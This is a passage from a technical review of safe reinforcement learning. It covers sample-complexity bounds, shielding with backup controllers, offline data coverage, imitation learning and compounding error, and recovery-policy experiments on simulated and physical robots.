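where cₜ is the safety cost at step t and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding the budget d. This can express a deadline for recovery. If each step outside the safe set costs 1, γ is 0.99 and d is 9.6, a system that starts outside and stays in the safe set once it arrives meets the budget exactly when it returns within 10 steps.

Lu and Yi prove that, up to constants and logarithms, a learner with a generative model needs

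SA × [1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)]

samples. The first term is the price of a reward within ε of the comparison policy's. The second is the price of safety. The margin ρ is the amount by which the comparison policy's violation probability stays below δ. The upper bound covers starts outside the safe set if the constraint expresses a deadline as above. It assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which is computationally hard in general. The learned policy meets the constraint on average over the assumed starting states, so it may do badly from a rare one.

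In a simulated power grid with a battery, the learner had to keep the probability of excessive overloads below 15%. It returned a policy in 59 of 60 runs with 1,500 samples per state-action pair, and it found the best permitted policy in all 60 runs with 5,000 samples per pair.

The lower bound explains why the safety term is unavoidable. Lu and Yi construct systems in which each of S − 2 states has one safe action, which the learner isn't told. Every action usually leaves the system in the same state, but the other actions are slightly more likely than the safe one to cause a failure. All rewards are zero, so the learner only has to satisfy the safety constraint. Lu and Yi prove that any policy that satisfies it must mostly use the safe action in at least 31 of every 32 of these states. A learner that produces a safe policy must therefore have identified almost all the safe actions.

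Suppose γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.001. In the construction, the safe action causes a failure in 0.25% of steps and the others in 0.378%. A failure counts as a violation if it happens within about 100 steps. The probability of a violation is 22.1% with the safe action and 31.5% with any other, while the constraint permits 22.2% on average over the starting states. A policy can therefore choose an unsafe action in only about 1% of the states. One sample provides about 0.00025 nats of evidence for telling a safe action from an unsafe one. Choosing between two possibilities required 3.2 nats earlier, which would take about 13,000 samples here. Four actions in each of 48 states would take roughly 2.5 million samples.

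These systems start in states that satisfy the constraint, and a violation counts even though the system then moves to a safe state, so the lower bound applies to preventing violations. The argument would probably also apply to recovery by a deadline if the actions differed slightly in their chance of returning the system to a safe state, but Lu and Yi do not prove that case.

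## What does a backup controller guarantee during learning?

Designers can give a learner a way back to safety so that it doesn't have to find one itself. In shielding, a backup controller takes over whenever the learner's next action might lead to a state from which the backup could no longer return the system to safety. Control engineers described a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 1998 as a way to upgrade controllers in running systems. Unlike the rescue that Chen and colleagues assume, which works from every state, a backup controller works only from some states, so the shield has to keep the learner within them.

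At every step, the shield predicts the trajectory that would result from taking the learner's proposed action once and then following the backup controller for N steps. If that trajectory stays in the constraint set and reaches the backup's invariant set, the shield applies the learner's action; otherwise it applies the backup's.

In the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and let the constraint be |x| ≤ 2. The backup pushes the state towards zero, using the full input if needed, and can keep it within |x| ≤ 1 forever. At x = 1, the learner proposes an input of +0.5, which would lead to 1.7. The backup would need four steps to return from 1.7 to |x| ≤ 1, so a shield with N = 5 allows the action. A shield with N = 3 blocks it, although the state is recoverable. At x = 1.3, the same input would lead to 2.06, which violates the constraint, so the backup takes over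 and brings the state to 1.06.

### Predicting the return with an uncertain model

The example assumes an exact model, as did early shields for continuous systems. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a Gaussian process fitted to observed transitions. For each state and action, it predicts the mean change in state, with an error bar that reflects noise, disturbances and a lack of data. The shield applies the model and the backup controller repeatedly to compute an ellipsoid for each future step that should contain the true state at that step. The learner may act only if every ellipsoid lies inside the constraint set and the last one is also inside the invariant set.

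Goodall and Belardinelli call a state ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system can take the learner's action and then return under the backup controller within N steps without violating the constraint. This is narrower than "recoverable" as used so far, because it excludes returns that pass through a violation and states already in violation.

The permitted risk determines the size of the ellipsoids. For a risk of 0.0001, they extend 3.7 standard deviations from the mean. The shield could instead simulate returns and count the failures, but it would need about 46,000 returns without a failure to confirm a risk of 0.0001 with 99% confidence. It would also have to repeat this for every action. In Goodall and Belardinelli's timings for a pole balanced on a cart, a check over 40 steps took 2.8 seconds with the ellipsoids and 47 seconds with 5,000 simulated returns, which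 are enough to confirm only a risk of about 0.001.

### How the small risks add up

Suppose a designer accepts a 5% risk of at least one violation in a run of 500 steps. Dividing this risk evenly gives a limit of 0.05/500 = 0.0001 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the shield enforces this limit at each step, the total risk is at most 5%.

The proof assumes that the system starts inside the invariant set, where the backup can keep it. The learner acts only after the shield confirms that a return is possible. If the next check fails, the backup carries out the last confirmed return. A violation can therefore happen only if one of at most 500 confirmed returns fails. By the union bound, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the failure probabilities, 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, whether or not the failures are independent.

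If a run has no fixed end, a constant risk allowance per step would eventually add up to more than any limit on total risk. The designer can instead shrink the allowance over time, for example in proportion to 1/(t + 1)² at step t. With a total risk of 5%, the first step gets an allowance of 3% and the 500th gets about one in eight million. Between those steps, the ellipsoids grow from 1.9 to 5.2 standard deviations, so the shield becomes stricter the longer the system runs.

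Goodall and Belardinelli leave a gap when they apply this theorem to the ellipsoids. A whole return must succeed with probability 0.9999, but they set this level for each predicted state separately. In the worst case, the risks over 40 predicted states add up to 0.4% per return, and the bound for 500 returns exceeds 100%. Dividing the allowed failure probability by 40 would fix this and enlarge the ellipsoids only from 3.7 to 4.6 standard deviations.

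The theorem also requires the model's error bars to be correct, which Goodall and Belardinelli assume is true with probability 1 − δ. The chance δ that they are wrong adds to the 5%. The predicted states must also be close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this with 5,000 simulated returns per task. In one navigation task, 13 of 21 predicted steps failed the test, including the last nine. The deviations were small, and they consider them mostly negligible. But the shield depends on events with a probability of one in 10,000, and 5,000 simulations provide little evidence about events that rare.

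### Safe at the end of training

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, it had a perfect safety record on all ten. On seven tasks, including two ties, it also had the highest reward of the methods with perfect safety. The comparison included two older shields that were given the exact dynamics and ran without noise.

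These figures exclude early training, when protection matters most. Violations did occur then, before the model's error bars were reliable. The learned policy was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training, so the shield has to stay in place afterwards.

The shielded learner's caution sometimes reduced its reward considerably. In a task that required moving the cart at a target speed while balancing the pole, it earned 31 points on average, while CPO earned 152 and PPO-Lag earned 171. The safety probability was 98% for CPO and 81% for PPO-Lag.

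The most complex task was a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables. The robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but this was entirely due to the backup. The shield intervened at every step, so the learner never controlled the robot.

### Rules with a memory, and a million visits

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a rule might require a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends shielding to any safety rule that a machine with finitely many states can track. It adds the machine's state, here a counter with 31 values, to the state of the system, and the shield then has to avoid certain combined states. Surfacing late does not undo a missed deadline, so the guarantee cannot cover recovery from a violation of this kind.

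RECREG learns its backup policy instead of receiving it from the designer. One policy pursues the reward, while a second minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. If the transition probabilities are known, the shield can calculate the risk of every action in advance and works from the first step of training. If they are unknown, RECREG can estimate them by counting transitions. The safety theorem for this mode applies once the learner has visited every state-action pair on the order of

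S / p²

times, leaving out constants and a logarithm. Here p is the largest share of probability that the estimated model may assign to the wrong next states. With S = 50, A = 4 and p = 0.1, this is 5,000 visits to each of 200 pairs, or a million in total.

Even a million visits would be too few for a useful shield, because prediction errors can add up from step to step. If an unsafe action can take up to H steps to cause a violation, p must be smaller than the permitted risk per step divided by H. The table shows the consequences for H = 10.

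| Permitted risk per step | Required p | Visits to each pair | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no protection) | 0.1 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 50 million | 10 billion |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 500 billion | 100 trillion |

The last row uses the allowance from the 500-step example. At fifty samples per second, 100 trillion visits would take about 60,000 years.

The required visits also include state-action pairs that the shield is meant to block. Suppose 20 of the 200 pairs cause a violation 10% of the time. Visiting each of them 5,000 times would cause about 10,000 violations. If the shield blocks them, the learner never completes the required visits, and the theorem does not apply. A generative model would solve the problem. Without one, the designer could treat every unvisited pair as unsafe, but then the learner could never discover that a new action is safe if experience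 in one state gives no information about another.

Goodall and Belardinelli report that RECREG met the required safety level in almost all of their tests with finitely many states, and fell short mainly in larger state spaces. With known transition probabilities, for example, it was safe 99.7% of the time in a small Pacman game that required 99%, and 95.1% of the time in a streaming task that required 96%, a difference within the margin of error. These results come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they do not show how many violations occurred while the model was being learned.

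### Exploring outwards from a safe set

In a continuous system, smoothness can let the learner use what it learns in one state to judge others, because an input that is safe in one state is usually also safe in a very similar one. The learner can therefore take measurements near the edge of the region it knows to be safe and gradually expand that region.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a robot with known dynamics and unknown obstacle locations. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), the constraints are known and the dynamics are not. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also learns the dynamics, but limits the expected total cost of an episode instead of forbidding every violation. All three papers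 prove that a finite amount of data is enough.

| Paper | What enough data buys | What the learner must have at the start | Resets needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prajapat and colleagues (2024) | Knowledge of the constraint to within ε wherever the robot can safely go and return | The dynamics and a safe set | No |
| Prajapat and colleagues (2025) | A nearly optimal policy among those it can reach through safe changes | A safe set and a policy that stays in it under every plausible model | No |
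| Vignola and colleagues | A nearly optimal policy among those it can reach through safe changes | A policy that meets the cost limit, with a margin, under every plausible model | Yes |

The 2024 paper shows where the bound on the amount of data comes from. The learner measures only where its uncertainty about the constraint is at least ε, so the squared uncertainties at n measurements add up to at least nε². A smooth function has only a limited amount to reveal, which also puts an upper limit on this sum. Together, the two limits give

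n / (βₙγₙ) ≤ 8 / (ε² ln(1 + 1/σ²)).

As in the bound of Berkenkamp and colleagues, γₙ measures how much n measurements can reveal. βₙ sets the width of the confidence intervals, and σ describes the measurement noise. For common models, βₙγₙ grows more slowly than n, so the learner eventually runs out of places that are both safe to visit and uncertain. With ε = σ = 0.1, βₙ = 11.5 and γₙ = 30, this happens after at most about 60,000 measurements. The learner then has an accurate map of the region it can safely explore, but it has learned nothing about how to return from outside it.

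If the dynamics are unknown, the learner can't be sure of reaching the state where it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues (2025) have the learner choose a policy that returns to the safe set under every plausible model and leads to an uncertain state under at least one of them. If the system doesn't go where that model predicts, the learner misses the measurement but finds out where the model was wrong. The learner doesn't have to return to the safe set after each measurement, as long as it is able to.

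The number of samples needed depends heavily on how prediction errors grow. If the system multiplies deviations by 1.2 at each step, an error of 0.001 in the one-step prediction can grow to 0.19 over 20 steps. The required number of samples rises with the inverse square of the permitted one-step error, so reducing the 20-step error to 0.001 would take about 35,000 times as many samples. A feedback policy that damps deviations avoids this growth, but the designer needs to know a stabilising controller.

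They also prove that, for very smooth dynamics with n state variables, every method needs at least on the order of (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(n/2) samples in the worst case. Their method needs at most on the order of (1/ε²)(ln(1/ε))^(2n). For six state variables and ε = 0.1, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 1,800, ignoring constants.

In simulations of a drone described by six variables and a racing car described by four, their method accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as two alternatives, one that did not learn and one that explored for the first 500 or 1,000 steps before turning to the task. Each result is an average over ten runs.

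The "sampling" in the title of Vignola and colleagues' paper means drawing many possible models of the dynamics, not running trials. Their learner accepts a policy only if it meets the cost limit in all of these models. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics. With moderate values for the other quantities in the formula, the theory requires about 5,000 models for two state variables and six billion for six. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice.

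In their simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the learner stayed within the cost limit in every episode, while a version that relied on the average model exceeded it in both tasks. They also tested a small remote-controlled race car driving around an obstacle. Starting from a policy trained on recorded drives, the car improved its reward in three runs and stayed within its cost limit. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a limit above zero permits some contact. For this test they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, to which the theorem does not apply.

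### The designer supplies the way back

Shielding works with any learner, including any neural network, because its proof depends only on the backup controller and the model. It also lets the learner operate in a larger region than the invariant set alone. But the designer must already have a controller that works from at least some states, and the sample counts don't include the effort of obtaining it. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli calculated the backup from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics. Without such a model, the designer would first have to learn a stabilising controller from data. RECREG can learn its backup, but its theorem applies only if that backup already keeps the total risk within the limit from every starting state.

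The theorem of Vignola and colleagues could formally cover a start outside the safe set. If each step outside has a cost of 1 and the limit is 10, the theorem guarantees that the system spends at most ten steps per episode outside on average. But the learner must begin with a policy that meets this limit under every plausible model, so it must already be able to return to the safe set. Further samples can then improve how it returns or increase the reward it earns along the way.

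For the other methods, a designer could extend the switching rule to starting states that violate the constraint. The rule would ignore the constraint until the system satisfies it again, and the check would estimate whether the backup can bring the system back from that state. If it can, the learner is not needed for the return. Otherwise, more samples will not help unless the backup changes.

A system that explores only outwards from its safe set may also never collect the data needed to learn recovery. It cannot cross an unsafe region to explore what is beyond it.

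## What must the training data contain for the bounds to hold?

A learner that cannot explore unsafe states has to rely on records of them, and a good controller leaves few. Suppose the system was outside its safe set in 0.1% of the one million steps in a log. The learner then has 1,000 samples of unsafe states. With 50 unsafe states and four actions, that is an average of five samples per state-action pair, and fewer for actions the controller avoided.

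The coverage ratio measures the mismatch between such a log and the recovery policy. If d(s, a) is the share of its steps in which the policy takes action a in state s, and μ(s, a) is the share of that pair in the log, the ratio is

C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where the maximum is over all state-action pairs. If unsafe states make up 0.1% of the log and 50% of the recovery policy's steps, C is at least 500. It is higher if the policy prefers actions that are rare in the log. For example, if the log contains all four actions equally often in each unsafe state and the policy always takes the same one, C is at least 2,000. If the policy relies on an action that the log does not contain at all, C is infinite.

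The 50% depends on the length of a run. A policy that returns in 10 steps spends half of a 20-step run outside the safe set, but only 1% of a 1,000-step run. As the run grows longer, the share tends to zero, so a log with no unsafe states could seem to cover the policy perfectly. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) studies learners that maximise long-run average reward. It proves that covering the states a policy visits in the long run is not enough, and that the data must also cover states outside that long-run pattern. In recovery, these include all the unsafe states, because the policy visits them only temporarily.

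### How the ratio enters the bounds

If a learner needs m samples of a pair that the policy visits in a share d of its steps, and the ratio for that pair is C, the log must contain about mC/d samples in total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a bound, also proportional to C, that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021. Apart from a factor for the length of a run, a number of samples proportional to SC/ε² is enough to find a policy within ε of the best, where S is the number of states. With C = 500, this bound requires 500 times as much data as with a log produced by the best policy itself. If C is infinite, no method can guarantee a better policy than the one that produced the log.

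Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, derive a bound for offline safe reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed record and must respect a cost limit. Their method first trains a policy to reduce the cost and then trains it to earn more reward, with a penalty that keeps the cost down. With probability 1 − δ, the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most a constant times

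√(CW/N) / (1 − γ)².

N is the number of samples, and W is roughly the number of parameters in the neural network times its number of layers. Keeping the excess below ε therefore takes on the order of CW/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. If each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1, the bound can cover episodes that start outside it. For C = 500, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and a three-layer network with 10,000 parameters, the formula gives 1.5 quadrillion samples, which would take almost a million years to collect at fifty per second. The formula shows how the required number of samples changes with C, but it isn't useful for deciding how much data to collect.

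The published proof also has a gap that matters for rare states. It uses C to limit the largest error in the predicted cost of any state-action pair, but C limits only the average error over the pairs the policy visits. A badly wrong prediction for a pair that makes up a millionth of the log may hardly affect that average. Older analyses of offline learning obtain a similar dependence on C from averages alone, so the way the bound scales with C is probably right.

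Yang and colleagues assume that C is finite for every policy the learner considers, including poor ones. In the example, a policy that never leaves the unsafe states has a ratio of at least 1,000. Their method keeps the learned policy close to the one that produced the log, but it measures closeness as an average over the log. Unsafe states have only 0.1% of the weight in that average, so the method barely constrains the policy there.

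Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, require the log to cover only one optimal policy. Many constrained methods, including PPO-Lag, use an adjustable penalty, so they have to estimate the cost of every policy they try. If a policy visits states missing from the log, its cost estimate is unreliable, and so is the penalty. Ko and colleagues avoid this by optimising the visit frequencies directly, as multiples of those in the log. They prove that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to come within ε of both the best reward and the constraints. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) had already achieved this efficiently for systems with a linear structure. The newer theorem assumes that the designer knows an upper limit on C and that the learner can represent the correct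 frequencies and the correct value of every policy.

A learner that gives more weight to bad runs needs more data still. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds that depend on a version of the coverage ratio and grow exponentially with |β|/(1 − γ), where β sets the attitude to risk. With γ = 0.99, increasing |β| from 0.1 to 0.2 raises this exponent from 10 to 20 and multiplies the exponential by about 22,000.

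A user can calculate the log's share of each pair in the coverage ratio by counting, but the recovery policy's share depends on where its actions lead, which the learner is still trying to find out. Counting can still show that a log is useless. In a deterministic system, if no recorded step leads from an unsafe state into the safe set, C is infinite for every policy that returns. The log does not need to contain a complete return, because the learner can combine the beginning of one run with the end of another if both pass through the same state.

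### Expert demonstrations can have perfect coverage and still fail

Many robots learn by imitation, fitting a policy to the states and actions recorded while an expert demonstrates the task. The coverage ratio of these data is 1 for the expert's own policy, the lowest possible value. But the learner's policy differs slightly from the expert's, so it reaches states the expert never visited.

When there are finitely many actions, a learner can often match the expert's action exactly, and its total error then grows at most polynomially with the length of the run. Exact agreement may be impossible when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n samples are enough to predict the expert's action to within about 1/n, but the learner almost never predicts it exactly.

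Small errors can then grow from step to step, which is known as compounding error. In the system x′ = 1.2x + u, suppose the expert holds the state at 0, and an error by the learner moves it to 0.01. If the learner has not learned to correct deviations, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. It reaches 0.95 after 25 steps, and one step later the system is outside the safe set |x| ≤ 1. After 31 steps the state has passed 2.5, and return is impossible. An initial error of 0.001 would delay this by only about 13 steps. If the learner instead made a new error of 0.01 in the same direction at every step, the deviation would pass 0.95 after 17 steps.

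Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can rule out this kind of growth from expert demonstrations alone if the system may be unstable. They construct a family of systems, each with an expert that stabilises it. From n demonstrations, a learner can reproduce the expert's actions in the expert's own states with an error of order εₙ. When the learner controls the system for H steps, however, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least a constant times

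min(2ᴴεₙ, 1)

for at least one system in the family. This holds even for policies that act randomly or remember the entire run. If εₙ is 1/n, every additional step doubles the number of demonstrations needed for the same bound, and 20 steps multiply it by about a million. The construction needs a sufficiently large number of state variables, about 30 for H = 20.

In the earlier pair of systems, x′ = 1.5x + u and x′ = −1.5x + u, an expert that holds the state at 0 produces identical demonstrations, with zero state and zero input throughout. If an error then moves the state to 0.01, the demonstrations do not determine whether the learner should apply a positive or a negative input. Memory solves the problem for this pair, but the theorem shows that no such remedy works in general once there are enough state variables. Knowing the dynamics would help, because the learner could then consider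 only policies that stabilise the system.

Even a system that comes to rest by itself can have this problem, because a wrong correction can destabilise it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for smooth policies, with or without a fixed level of random noise, the error can grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the policy is. In their simulation of such a system, purely random inputs did better than every learned policy because the effects of the random inputs did not build up.

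These theorems compare the learner with the expert from the same starting states and do not involve a safe set. They apply to starting states outside a safe set only if the expert's demonstrations also begin there.

### Why spread-out data help

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation works if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out. At each step after the first, the states must have a probability density that varies gradually over some region, except for a small fraction η of states near its edge or outside it. The expert must damp deviations, and both policies must be smooth. If the learner's error e on the expert's states is small enough, its extra cost over H steps is at most a constant times

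H(e + √η).

The bound grows linearly with the length of the run instead of doubling at every step. Its constant factor grows with the square of the number of state variables.

A policy that is accurate across a whole neighbourhood must also respond correctly to small deviations. Suppose the expert in the system x′ = 1.2x + u applies u = −0.7x, which halves the state at each step, and the learner fits u = −kx. Any k between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises the system. If the recorded states extend 0.1 either side of zero and the learner matches the actions to within 0.01, its k is off by at most 0.1. If the states extend only 0.01 either side, the same accuracy allows an error of up to 1, so k could be as low as −0.3, and the state would then grow by 50% per step.

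### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

A skilled expert tends to produce narrow data, because it corrects deviations while they are small. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple way to widen the data. In half of the demonstrations, the system adds random noise to each action before carrying it out, but records the action the expert intended. The other half have no added noise. The learner then fits one policy to both halves.

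They prove that the learner's total squared deviation from the expert's path over T steps is at most a constant times

TE/σ²,

where E is its total squared action error on the combined data and σ is the size of the pushes. Doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter, as long as σ stays below a limit that depends on the smoothness of the dynamics and policies. The system may be unstable on its own, but deviations must die out exponentially while the expert is in control. The dynamics, the expert's policy and the learned policy must all be smooth.

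It also matters whether the data record the pushed actions or the intended ones. If they record the pushed actions, the learner has to fit the noise as well as the expert. In a simulation of a running robot, with pushes of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, recording the pushed actions was disastrous, while recording the intended actions improved the policy. The undisturbed runs are necessary because noise can shift the average path of a nonlinear system. Zhang and colleagues construct a pair of experts that a learner can distinguish from a single undisturbed run, while learning from noisy runs can leave a squared error proportional to σ⁴.

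Unlike many system identification methods, this one does not need persistent excitation. The learner's errors and the random noise both affect the system through the learner's actions, so the noise gives the best coverage of the directions in which errors would grow fastest. Directions that the inputs barely affect need little data, because the learner's errors barely affect them either.

In simulations of the running robot and a humanoid, adding noise worked about as well as methods in which the expert repeatedly corrects the learner. Zhang and colleagues also studied action chunking, in which the robot executes several actions before using a new observation. They proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent compounding error if the system is stable without feedback. On the unstable running robot, chunking made performance much worse.

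Noise produces only a limited range of states to recover from. If the expert halves the state at each step and the pushes are at most 0.1, the state never gets further than 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 from zero. To take it beyond |x| = 1, the pushes would have to exceed 0.5, the input limit in the earlier example, and larger pushes also use up more of the safety margin. A learner can learn from moderate noise to correct small deviations before they become violations, but to learn to get up after a fall, it also needs the expert to demonstrate getting up. Falls also violate the smoothness condition, because hitting the floor changes the robot's speed abruptly. Zhang and colleagues expect similar results for piecewise-smooth dynamics, but have not proved them.

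### Mixed results on an assembly task

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tested the effect of adding noise to demonstrations for a simulated robot that picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. The experiments used five noise levels and left between 60% and 90% of the demonstrations undisturbed. Moderate values raised the success rate both when the robot used a new observation after every action and when it executed eight or more actions between observations, but poorly chosen values lowered it.

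This did not test the theorem directly, because the theorem assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state, while the scripted expert followed plans and waited for periods that the learner could not observe. The learner also predicted 15 actions at a time. In the noisy demonstrations, the later actions in each sequence were responses to random pushes, so the robot should not necessarily repeat the whole sequence.

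The same simulations suggest that compounding error matters most when data are scarce. With 100 demonstrations from an expert without hidden plans, the robot did best when it executed four actions per observation. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to compounding error at shorter intervals. With 200 demonstrations, the robot did best when it used a new observation after every action, and increasing this to 1,000 demonstrations made little further difference. The task is slow and a low-level controller steadies the arm, so a fast, unstable system might need far more data.

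Zeng and colleagues also collected demonstrations of recovery from the learner's own mistakes. After each failed run, a person marked the moment when it began to go wrong, and the expert completed the task from a simulation reset to that moment. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections, which mainly reduced missed insertions and screwing errors. The corrections did not stop the robot from repeating the same alignment movement until time ran out, because they still depended on information that the learner lacked. Across all settings, the person had to mark 1,500 failed runs.

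### Starting in difficult states on purpose

A designer who can choose where runs start can make unsafe states more common in the data. Suppose half of all runs start outside the safe set and spend 10 of their 20 steps there. Unsafe states then make up 25% of the data. If the policy's actions are equally well represented, the ratio falls from 500 in the first example to 2.

Cao, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-model-guided Worst-case Sampling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate training on the boundary of the safe set. Their set contains the states s for which sᵀPs ≤ 1, where the matrix P describes an ellipsoid, and they call a state "worst-case" if sᵀPs = 1. A small disturbance can push the system out of the set from there. Their algorithm describes each boundary state by n − 1 angles, where n is the number of state variables. It tries q values of each angle and starts one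 episode from every resulting state. After p passes, the number of episodes is

pq(q − 1)ⁿ⁻² + pq.

A pole balanced on a cart has four state variables (n = 4), and setting p = 2 and q = 5 gives 170 episodes. With 12 state variables, the same p and q would give about 10.5 million episodes.

In the cart-pole simulation, the system violated its constraints in 1 of 170 training episodes with boundary starts and in 154 of 170 with random starts. When episodes continued after a violation, the figures were 0 and 85. But the random starts were harder, because Cao and colleagues drew them from a box with the same outer limits as the ellipsoid. In four dimensions an ellipsoid fills at most 31% of such a box, so at least 69% of random starts would be outside the safe set, and some may have made a violation unavoidable. Tests of the finished policies are better evidence. In one test, the policy trained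 from boundary starts kept the system inside the ellipsoid from many more states than the policy trained from random starts did.

The boundary belongs to the safe set, so training from it teaches the agent to avoid unsafe states. To teach recovery, a designer could use the same formula with sᵀPs = 4, which puts the starting states twice as far from the centre. This would require resets to unsafe states, which may be dangerous on a physical system. The designer would also have to exclude states from which recovery is impossible.

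### What else the data must satisfy

Coverage is only one of the assumptions behind these bounds. The table compares it with four others.

| Assumption | What breaks without it | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The learner has little or no evidence about states and actions it needs | Partly; the policy's own visit frequencies are unknown |
| Independent samples | The data contain less information than their number suggests | Largely, by measuring correlations and counting separate runs |
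| Persistent excitation | Several different systems fit the data equally well | Yes for a linear model; only near the recorded states otherwise |
| Fixed distribution of starting states | A good average can hide failures from starts that later become common | Only with a record of the starts that occur in use |
| Unchanging dynamics | Old samples describe a different system | Only in states that the system still visits |

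Ko and colleagues assume that individual transitions are independent, while the imitation theorems require independence only between whole runs. Consecutive readings from one run are usually very similar. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 1,000 readings give about as good an estimate of an average as 53 independent ones. The 1,000 unsafe samples in the first example might also come from only 50 falls of 20 steps each, in which case they would contain only 50 examples of how a fall begins.

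To check persistent excitation in a linear system, a user can measure how much the recorded inputs vary beyond what the state explains. Suppose the next state is ax + bu plus a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the controller adds random test inputs to its usual rule. After 100 steps with test inputs of size 0.01, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 1, so if b is 1, the user cannot be confident of its sign. Test inputs of size 0.1 reduce the standard error to 0.1.

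The distribution of starting states matters because the guarantees are averages over it. If 1% of training runs start outside the safe set, a policy that fails in all of those can still succeed in 99% of training runs. If half of the runs in use start outside the safe set, its success rate is at most 50%. A user who expects more such starts in use than in training can report the success rate for them separately.

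If the dynamics change, collecting more of the same data does not help. In the example with u = −0.7x, the state halves at each step when the input has its full effect. If wear reduces that effect to a quarter, the state grows by 2.5% per step, and a larger log from before the wear would only tighten the learner's estimate around the old value. Comparing predictions with new measurements can reveal such a change, but only in states the system still visits. A motor that has weakened only at high loads could pass every check during normal operation and fail in the first recovery that needs its full force.

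## How many trials have learned recovery policies used in experiments?

In the best-known experiments with learned recovery policies, experimenters collect as much data as seems practical rather than using such bounds to set the amount. They then train a policy and count the failures. The training data has ranged from 40 demonstrations to five million simulated steps. Most of these experiments test whether a policy can prevent a violation. Only one, from November 2026, starts policies from recorded failures and measures how often they recover.

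### A task policy, a recovery policy and a threshold

Most later methods build on the design that Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues presented in *Recovery RL* (2020). It has two policies. The task policy pursues the reward and ignores safety, and the recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. A third component, the safety critic, estimates the risk of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ].

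Here cₜ is 1 if the system violates a constraint t steps from now, and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the first violation, so Q is the probability of a violation, discounted by how far away it is. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If Q is above a threshold ε, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

The discount γ and the threshold ε together determine how early the recovery policy takes over. A violation that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk of γᵏ. In a simulated task where a robot had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any, one version of the method used γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25. Since 0.75⁴ is 0.32 and 0.75⁵ is 0.24, the recovery policy takes over at most four steps before an inevitable violation. If the system entered a dead end five steps before the violation, the takeover comes too late. Another version used γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.35, which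 allows a takeover up to six steps before the violation.

The task policy also has to learn from steps where the recovery policy overrode it. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the outcome of each such step with the action the task policy had proposed, so that the policy learns what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

Before the task policy starts learning, the critic and the recovery policy train on examples of violations. Experimenters produce these on purpose, for instance by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. Thananjeyan and colleagues used 8,000 to 20,000 samples for each of six simulated tasks, of which 363 to 3,466 contained a violation. For a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, they used 6,000 samples, including 649 with violations.

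They measured success by dividing the number of completed tasks by the number of violations, after adding one to each. This ratio was 2 to 20 times the next-best method's in simulation and 3 times on the robot. Similar ratios can hide large differences in risk. For example, a learner with 100 successes and 9 violations scores 10.1, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11. The violation counts appear only in charts.

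In Recovery RL, the critic predicts violations under the current task and recovery policies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) instead trains a recovery policy on offline data first, then estimates how safe each state is when that policy acts as safely as it can. The agent then switches to the recovery policy where the dead ends begin, so the task policy can explore everything short of them.

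### An hour of demonstrations for a robot arm

In *Failure-Aware RL* (January 2026), Li, Lei and colleagues use reinforcement learning to improve a task policy already trained on demonstrations. Their critic is a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen over the next few steps if the task policy stays in control. They train the recovery policy on demonstrations of escapes from near-failures, then keep it fixed.

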